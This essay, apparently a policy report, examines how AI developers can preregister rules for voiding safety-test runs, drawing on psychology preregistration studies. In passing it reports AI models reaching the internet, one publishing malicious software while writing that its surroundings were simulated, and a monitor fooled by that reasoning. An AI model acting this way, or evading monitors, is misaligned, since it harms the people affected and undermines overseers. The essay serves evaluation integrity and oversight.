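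The counted runs serve as a control. Reviewers who receive only voided runs know that somebody thought each one was faulty, and they may look for a fault. If reviewers who see both kinds would also void six of the 16 counted runs, the rule is loose enough to dismiss more than a third of ordinary runs, and their agreement with the developer on the voided runs is weak evidence that those runs were faulty.

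Suppose the reviewers agree with the developer's dismissal of three of the four passing runs but only two of the 12 failing ones. Restoring the other 11 runs gives 18 failures in 95, or 18.9%, instead of the 9.5% the developer reported. This is more useful than a probability because it provides a corrected score and a list of disputed runs.

Blinding can fail because a model that is about to do something prohibited may behave oddly before the fault, and a reviewer may then guess how the run ended. The auditor can ask reviewers to write down their guesses. If the guesses are much better than chance, the reviewers weren't blind, and their judgments deserve less weight.

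Blind review of the voided runs can't find faults that the evaluators overlooked in the results they liked, so the auditor has to search the passing runs. In one version of the example, 60% of all runs had a blemish that the reviewers would accept as a reason for voiding, but the reviewers read only seven passing transcripts. Of the 76 passing runs left in the count, 44 had such a blemish. An auditor who read five of those 76, chosen at random, would have a 99% chance of finding at least one. The developer would then have to void all the blemished passing runs or restore all 16 voided runs, and either choice would bring the failure rate back to 20%.

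A small sample is enough here because the flaw is so common. If only one passing run in 50 had it, the auditor would probably need to search every transcript, most likely with an AI model's help.

### What a search of transcripts can miss

Anthropic's search for models that had reached the internet shows that a search can miss incidents by leaving out relevant transcripts. The first scan, of roughly 141,000 runs, used an AI agent to search the records but missed a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access. Staff came across these in August while collecting material for METR and found the fourth incident in them. Reading the first 141,000 transcripts more carefully wouldn't have uncovered it.

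Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million that matched. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

Finding the four known incidents is a sensible check, but a search that missed half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic designed this search after it knew about the four, so it may be worse at finding incidents that look different. An auditor can test a search more directly by planting known faults in copies of the transcripts, some in passing runs and some in failing ones, and counting how many of each the search finds.

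What the tested model writes can also mislead an AI reviewer. Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the transcript in which Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could see the model's reasoning, and about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the instructions, the tool calls and their results. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, which apparently led the monitor to treat the attack as allowed.

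These figures are for one incident, and hiding the reasoning from the monitor won't work in every case. In the incident with the internal research model, the monitor caught the harm only because the model's reasoning described it, and the monitor flagged nothing in the tool calls or results. An auditor should therefore have the monitor read each transcript both with and without the reasoning, and examine the runs where its findings differ.

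When deciding whether to dismiss a result, reviewers often have to judge whether a fault misled the model. The model's own explanation is the most convenient evidence, as it was for Anthropic's first account of the incidents. If a developer dismisses a harmful action because the model wrote that nothing was real, an auditor should check whether the rest of the transcript supports that claim.

### Configuration records for every run

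Evaluators sometimes discover a fault months after a test. Suppose they learn in June that one version of the harness has been dropping some tool replies since March. If every run has a record of its harness version, they can list all the affected runs in minutes, without looking at any scores. Otherwise, they have to search the transcripts for signs of missing replies. They have probably read the failed runs more closely, so they will recognise the fault more often in those. The dismissals can then be biased towards failures, even if the fault had nothing to do with the outcome.

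A fault may also come to light in somebody else's test. According to a commentary in SC Media, Irregular, the company that supplied Anthropic's exercises, traced its customers' public disclosures to the same problem in one evaluation scenario. OpenAI was another of those customers. The commentary argues that anyone who pays for an evaluation should receive a dated record of each run, which would include:

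- the version of the harness or test environment
- the network access that was actually in force
- the permitted targets
- the model and its safeguards
- whether other customers shared the environment
- an identifier for the stored evidence.

It also recommends contracts that require evaluators to tell customers about a serious fault in any system their runs used, even if the fault was found in another customer's test. Customers could then ask which of their past runs used the faulty configuration. This is one columnist's proposal, with no figures on how many evaluators already keep such records, but the reasoning is sound, because a customer with no record can't tell whether a result it relied on is still valid.

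The record has to show the actual configuration, which may differ from what the evaluators intended. A settings sheet for Anthropic's exercises would presumably have listed the machines as having no internet access. The harness could instead repeat the readiness check for internet access at the start of each run and log the result.

Records should also include the provider's reason for ending each reply, which Gringras did not keep. In the main IatroBench run, GPT-5.2 returned 86 blank responses. An earlier version of the paper attributed them to a content filter that removed finished answers. But the study's own software had labeled a reply as filtered whenever it had no text and had used more than 100 tokens. Of the 86 blanks, 85 had used exactly the 2,048 tokens that the study allowed, so they may have hit the limit before producing any visible text. The latest version says the cause is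 unknown.

The missing field matters because the blanks were split so unevenly between physicians and patients. Seventy-three came from the 220 questions that a physician appeared to be asking, and none came from the 220 matching questions from patients. In the smaller set of responses with detailed scores, GPT-5.2 appears to help patients more than physicians if the blanks are counted, but the reverse if they are excluded. If a filter removed the answers, the blanks reflect how OpenAI's service treats such questions. If the token limit cut the answers off, the study's own settings may have been at fault, and the case for excluding the blanks would be stronger.

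## How far preregistration limits post-hoc dismissal

A developer that has preregistered a dismissal rule can still void a run for a reason that isn't in the rule. But anyone who compares the report with the rule can see this, and the developer then has to defend the decision or make a weaker claim. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) makes a similarly modest case for registering machine-learning studies. It says that registration lets readers separate planned decisions from later ones, and that it discourages, but doesn't necessarily prevent, researchers from making choices after seeing the data.

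Preregistration can limit post-hoc dismissal only if the rule is specific, somebody compares it with the report, and the developer faces consequences for departing from it. Psychologists have studied how specific registered plans are and how closely researchers follow them.

### How specific registered exclusion rules are

Bakker, Veldkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations*, scored 105 plans from the Open Science Framework. Researchers had written 53 of them on a short form with little guidance and 52 on a detailed form with 26 questions. For each plan, two coders judged how far it limited 29 choices that researchers could otherwise make after seeing the data. Four of these choices resemble the decision to void a run.

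| Choice | No limit, short form | No limit, detailed form | Full limit, short form | Full limit, detailed form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which participants to include | 45% | 15% | 28% | 35% |
| How to treat outliers | 85% | 58% | 9% | 23% |
| How to treat missing data | 81% | 29% | 0% | 6% |
| Discarding data during collection without blinding | 96% | 96% | 0% | 0% |

Nearly all the other plans set a partial limit, for example by saying that the researchers would remove outliers without defining an outlier.

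The detailed form made researchers much more likely to mention exclusion, but only slightly more likely to write a rule that someone else could apply. It did not improve the last choice in the table, the one closest to an evaluator voiding runs as results come in. Its questions didn't address that choice directly, and Bakker and colleagues found that low scores were most common where the form didn't ask. A form for AI evaluations should therefore ask about crashed containers, provider outages and broken scorers by name, because a general question about "exclusions" might only get an answer about malformed replies.

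The researchers chose their own forms, so some of the difference may exist because careful researchers preferred the detailed one. That preference doesn't affect the low scores that both forms received.

### How often researchers depart from their own rules

In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) collected every article that earned a "Preregistered" badge in the journal *Psychological Science* between February 2015 and November 2017. They found 27 studies whose plans were accessible and detailed enough to compare with the published articles. Two studies followed their plans in every respect and one disclosed all its deviations. The other 24 had at least one deviation that they did not fully disclose.

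Exclusion criteria were among the most common problems. Seventeen of the 27 studies departed from their registered criteria, and only five of these disclosed every change. In 12 studies researchers added a criterion that wasn't in the plan, and in eight they failed to report one that was.

Claesen and colleagues don't treat these deviations as evidence of manipulation, and they didn't measure how much any of them changed a result. Some were probably harmless. Several researchers said they hadn't listed removing duplicate internet addresses because everyone does it. An AI evaluator could say the same about repeating a run after a timeout, but repeating only the failures can change a score considerably.

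One of the studies handled an unplanned exclusion well. It removed eight participants under its registered criterion and four more who had clearly misunderstood the task. The article identified the four whom the plan did not cover and reported that including them changed none of the results.

The 27 studies were early attempts from a single journal, and researchers may have improved since. Claesen and colleagues cite a review of 20 gambling studies registered between 2017 and 2020, which found undisclosed deviations in 65% but also better adherence over time. In *The potential of preregistration in psychology* (2024), van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues examined 300 studies and found that plans often lacked methodological details and that undisclosed deviations were frequent, so the problem was not limited to the first few years.

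The badge required researchers to declare that a plan existed and gave them a place to disclose deviations from it, but nobody reviewed the plans. This is a good reason to expect little from an AI developer's registered rule unless someone outside the company checks the report against the rule.

If registration strongly restrained researchers, registered studies should report fewer positive results than others. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) compared 193 registered psychology studies with 193 related unregistered ones and found neither a lower share of positive results nor smaller effects in the registered studies. However, *Study preregistration* (Wiseman and Watt, 2026) cites research on an early parapsychology scheme, a prototype of today's registered reports, in which researchers submitted their plans. Reports under that scheme contained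 fewer significant results than ordinary articles. If telepathy doesn't exist, every positive result for it is an error, so the drop is encouraging.

Neither comparison settles the question, because researchers who register may also choose different hypotheses or collect more data. The difference may arise because journals review the plan for a registered report before the study begins, while most of the badge studies had no such review.

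### Registering a test for the next model

Psychologists usually register a plan before they have data. An AI researcher can try 50 prompts on an existing model, pick the one that gives the desired answer, and then register it. The registration date would be accurate, but the plan would offer almost no protection against choosing a method by its results.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes that researchers develop their procedure on current models, register it with a precise description of which future models qualify, and then run it on the first qualifying model released afterwards. They can't have tuned the prompt to that model because it wasn't available yet.

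Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks in which the correct answer was known:

- Models judged whether each of 100 peer reviews from 2020 was written by a person or an AI. The reviews were older than public chatbots, so the true share of AI reviews was presumably zero. A result counted as manipulated if a model labelled at least 3% of them as AI.
- Models compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and chose the day with fewer calories. The second day was lower about half the time. A result counted as manipulated if a model chose the second day in at least 53% of pairs.

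The researchers tried 11 configurations, which varied the prompt, the randomness of the answers and the number of items per request. One prompt, for example, described the diet programme under study as promising. They ran these configurations on 14 models released before the study's registration and six released after it. Whenever a configuration produced a manipulated result, they checked whether it did so again on the next model.

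It failed to do so in 17 of 23 cases on the review task (73.9%) and in 32 of 44 on the diary task (72.7%). In the registered part of the experiment, seven configurations had produced manipulated results on GPT 5.4, the last of the earlier models, and six of them failed on Grok 4.20, the first of the later ones. Seven cases from one pair of models is a small sample, but the result agrees with the others.

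The 72.7% is less impressive than it looks. In the published results for the diary task, 44 of 184 usable results, or about 24%, reached 53%. Configurations that reached 53% on one model did so on the next in 12 of 44 cases, or 27%. Success on one model therefore hardly raised the chance of success on the next, which suggests that most of the "manipulated" results were luck. The 53% threshold makes this likely, since a fair coin gives at least 53 heads in 100 tosses about 31% of the time. Thomas and colleagues give 59% as the level needed for statistical significance, and only two of the 184 results reached it.

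Stopping researchers from selecting lucky results is still valuable, because many false findings arise that way. But the experiment provides less evidence about prompts that strongly push every model towards the same answer. Six of 23 manipulated results (26%) carried over on the review task, while only about 12% of all results were manipulated, so a few prompts probably did have a lasting effect.

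Waiting for a newer model without registering anything wouldn't give the same protection. At least one of the 11 configurations produced a manipulated result on four of the six later models, so a researcher free to search could still have found one.

These figures are about searching for a prompt, and they don't show how often registration would stop someone from blaming the harness. Once the new model has answered, a disappointed researcher can still claim that its provider had an outage or that its replies were corrupted. The exclusion rule in the plan limits such claims. Thomas and colleagues registered a simple rule. They repeat an unreadable answer once with the same settings, drop it if the second attempt also fails, and discard a model's results if more than half of its answers are unreadable.

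The registered rule is easy to apply without looking at which answer the researcher wanted, but it can exclude so many answers that the score is a poor estimate. The highest score on the diary task was 62.90%, from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. With 50 to 100 usable answers, only 39 out of 62 gives that percentage, so the rule must have removed 38 of the 100 pairs. Depending on the model's answers to those 38, its score on all 100 could have been anywhere from 39% to 77%.

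The protocol's timing could also be useful for dismissal rules. An outside evaluator could register its list of faults before a developer releases its next model, though a new model may need harness changes that introduce new faults.

### What a deviation should cost

Xu and Chen (2026), in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, set themselves an unusually severe penalty. They ran four registered studies of software that searches for a better harness by trying changes and keeping those that raise the score. The fourth study examined whether such a search ends up giving the same answer to nearly every question when one answer is more common in the questions it learns from.

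Xu and Chen were supposed to commit "render hashes", presumably fingerprints of the exact text sent to the models, before the first run on one of the fourth study's reserved sets of questions. They didn't, and they recorded the deviation after they knew the results. They therefore treat every result of that study as descriptive, not as a confirmed test of a hypothesis.

There is a good argument for this severity. Without the hashes, readers have to take Xu and Chen's word that the inputs hadn't changed. Once they knew the results, Xu and Chen also couldn't make an outcome-blind judgement about whether the missing hashes mattered, and a fixed penalty meant they didn't have to. The penalty probably made little difference in this case, because many of the study's intervals included zero and they would have had to report those comparisons as inconclusive anyway.

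Discarding a whole study for any departure from its preregistration is too blunt as a general rule. A missing fingerprint and a rewritten scorer would bring the same penalty, though the scorer is far more likely to have changed the result. An evaluator who expects to lose a whole study over a clerical error also has a reason to hide the error.

Downgrading a result to descriptive after a deviation from the plan would cause a more serious problem in a safety test. A developer whose model failed would be happy to call the result descriptive, since a descriptive failure might not block a release. It could skip a minor step in every plan and mention the omission only when the model failed. The penalty should therefore apply only to results that favour the developer. An evaluator could withdraw a pass because someone skipped a step, but a failure would stand unless it met the registered rule for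 dismissal.

Disclosure alone is sometimes not enough. Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, studied whether chatbots learn to match the dialect of the person writing to them. In ten families of open models, they examined the stage of training that teaches a model which of two replies people prefer. Their registered analysis found that this stage favoured matching prestigious varieties, such as British English, in nine of the ten families, but the evidence was clear in only two. A different analysis, chosen after registration, found the effect in all ten.

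Kou and colleagues report both results in the main text and list the predictions that failed, so a careful reader can see how much depends on the later choice. The abstract, however, gives only the finding for all ten families. The later analysis may well be better, but Kou and colleagues faced almost no penalty for making it the headline result. An AI developer could do the same by putting a 9.5% failure rate in its summary and the registered 20% in an appendix. A rule should therefore specify which figure appears in the summary and which one the release decision is based on.

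Some departures from a registered plan should hardly reduce a result's credibility. GPT 5.4 came out shortly before Thomas and colleagues registered their plan and wasn't on their registered list of earlier models, but they included it and disclosed that. Without it, the comparison would have started from GPT 5.3, and all five configurations that produced manipulated results on that model failed on Grok 4.20. Including GPT 5.4 made their result slightly worse, so nobody could reasonably accuse them of adding it to help their case. The paper reports the results for every model, so readers can check this.

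### Faults that nobody foresaw

The main objection to a fixed list of faults is that no one can foresee them all. Xu and Chen began their work because of a fault that few people would have listed. An earlier search had apparently improved the harness around a small model trained on research into ageing. A later audit found that the software had sent the model the reference answer to each question as part of the earlier conversation. The improvement had also appeared on a second set of questions, but that test couldn't reveal the error because every call contained it.

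Xu and Chen then inserted known defects into their own tests, one at a time, to see whether repeating a test would reproduce the false result. It did in nine of the 20 cases they could evaluate. An evaluator who reruns a test to check a claimed fault may therefore get the same false result and mistake it for confirmation.

Registering a plan wouldn't have repaired any of these tests. Claesen and colleagues accept that strictly following a methodologically flawed plan would be bad statistical judgement. They ask researchers to disclose and explain any change to the plan, and suggest comparing the planned analysis with the revised one.

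The model rule for the 100-run safety test allows for unforeseen faults by letting evaluators publish a second figure without the affected runs, but the release decision still uses the main figure. That works if the fault made the model look worse. The developer then has to repair the test and run it again, which takes time but doesn't put a dangerous model into use.

The rule works badly if the fault made the model look safer. Suppose the model commits the prohibited act in 8 of 100 runs, which is within the 10% limit. The evaluators then discover that the command for deleting files was broken in 30 of the runs, all of which the model passed. In the 70 runs where it could have deleted something, it failed eight times, a rate of 11.4%. The model would still pass under the rule as written, because the rule counts the 30 runs in which the model couldn't have failed.

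The rule therefore needs an exception for unlisted faults that could have hidden prohibited acts. In those cases, the less favourable figure should decide the release. This treats the developer unequally, but the developer can repair the test and repeat it, while the people a dangerous model might harm have no such remedy.

### Broad clauses and private pilots

A developer could cover unforeseen faults by registering a catch-all clause, such as "we will exclude runs affected by technical problems". It could then void the 12 failing runs in the original example and claim to have followed its plan.

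Preregistration plans are often vaguer than their writers realise. In the study by Bakker and colleagues, the two coders agreed only 14% of the time on how many hypotheses a plan contained. Trained readers who can't agree on what a study is testing are unlikely to agree on whether a slow network counts as a technical problem.

To test a clause before registering it, evaluators could give two people the same 20 practice transcripts and ask each which runs the clause would void. If the answers differ, the evaluators could rewrite the clause. This wouldn't catch every ambiguity, but a clause that two people interpret differently on practice runs will probably cause disagreement on real ones.

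Private pilots are harder to deal with, because a developer could run the whole test, see which faults would be convenient, and only then register a rule that covers them. As a partial solution for machine-learning studies, Hofman and colleagues suggest registering twice, once before developing the model and again before the final test. Similarly, evaluators of an AI system could register one version of the dismissal rule before their pilots and another afterwards, so that readers could see how the rule changed.

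Carro and colleagues point out that outside review can also make it risky to register a study that has already been run. The reviewer may require a change to the plan, and the evaluators can't go back and change how they ran the study. Even a small change, such as a different time limit, could expose them. This protection works only if the reviewer can insist on the change and later check that the evaluators made it.

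A developer might also register many plans in private and reveal only the one that worked. Suppose a researcher registered five of Thomas and colleagues' diary configurations separately, and each had an independent 27% chance of producing the desired result on the next model. At least one would succeed about 80% of the time. Thomas and colleagues reply that AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate plans and that the Open Science Framework makes plans public after a delay. These protections are useful for studies in those registries, but they don't cover a plan that a developer keeps on its own servers.

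### Time and secrecy

Developers often test a model in the last weeks before release. Carro and colleagues concede that their procedure isn't well suited to evaluations on very short timelines and may take more resources than alternatives. Sarafoglou, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) surveyed 355 researchers, most of whom had preregistered a study, and summed up the result in their title as "better science but more work".

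A dismissal rule should take much less time to write than a full research plan, because most of it can stay the same from one model to the next. For example, killing a container that is below its memory limit is a fault whichever model is running. The evaluators could write the rule once, at a quiet time, and update only the parts that depend on the new test. Carro and colleagues also report, without giving figures, that the UK AI Security Institute said in 2024 that it used preregistration to speed up its evaluations.

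Xu and Chen's studies show that researchers can register plans quickly. They froze four plans between 30 September and 3 November 2026, the last only eight days after the third. However, they controlled their own schedule, and the fourth study was the one that missed a required step.

A developer that needs the scores within a day and has no standing rule for voiding runs may have to go ahead without one. It can still publish the scores, but it shouldn't void any runs. The total would then include some broken runs, and readers could decide how much to trust it.

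The need for secrecy is a weaker objection to preregistration than lack of time, because evaluators could publish most of their rule for dismissing runs and keep only the tasks secret. They can't publish the details of a test that asks a model to design a pathogen or break into a particular system, but the rule rarely needs those details. For example, publishing "Replace the run if the host machine fails before the model receives the task" wouldn't help an attacker.

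Publishing the rule could cause a problem if it describes a weakness, such as a faulty component that would let an agent out of its sandbox. The evaluators could register that clause privately and publish the others.

### Who should hold the registration

Carro and colleagues argue that a dated plan is particularly useful when the developer and the evaluator belong to the same organisation or share interests. In those cases, neither should be the only one to hold the plan. A developer that stores its own plan can replace or lose the file. Giving the plan to a contractor that the developer pays to run the test is only slightly better, because the contractor may hope for more work and may be responsible for the fault.

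A suitable holder would be a public registry, a government institute or a review board whose income doesn't depend on the result. It needs to record when each plan arrived and count every plan for the same test. It also needs the right to confirm what a plan contained without the developer's permission. Otherwise, a developer with an unwelcome result could keep both the result and the plan secret. This risk is realistic, since METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post about GPT-5.6 Sol.

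Government institutes have interests too, because they rely on developers for early access to models. Depositing the same file with two holders would reduce this risk and would take very little extra work.

Someone also has to compare the plan with the report. The studies of psychology journals suggest that readers seldom do this unprompted and that researchers don't reliably report their own deviations. The holder could do it and publish a short list of the dismissed runs and the clause that covers each one. This might take an afternoon for a test with 100 runs and a specific rule.

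### Legal requirements

European law already requires some evaluations. According to Carro and colleagues, the EU AI Act includes evaluations in several key provisions, and its Code of Practice requires signatories to conduct state-of-the-art evaluations of the relevant systemic risks, designed with information from independent sources. That requirement concerns the quality of the test, but by itself it doesn't specify which faults justify voiding a run or require the developer to decide this before seeing the score.

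Carro and colleagues note that most jurisdictions require researchers to register a clinical trial's methods and analysis plan and have a regulator approve them in advance. But Goldacre and colleagues found that researchers still often depart from their registered outcomes without saying so. AI developers could probably depart from a dismissal rule in the same way if the law only required them to file it. The law would also have to give someone access to the logs and require them to check the records.

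Contracts could achieve some of this sooner. Carro and colleagues suggest that their procedure could serve as requirements in an evaluation contract. A government or company that buys access to a model could require the developer to deposit a dismissal rule before testing, and refuse any safety score that depends on a dismissal the rule doesn't cover.
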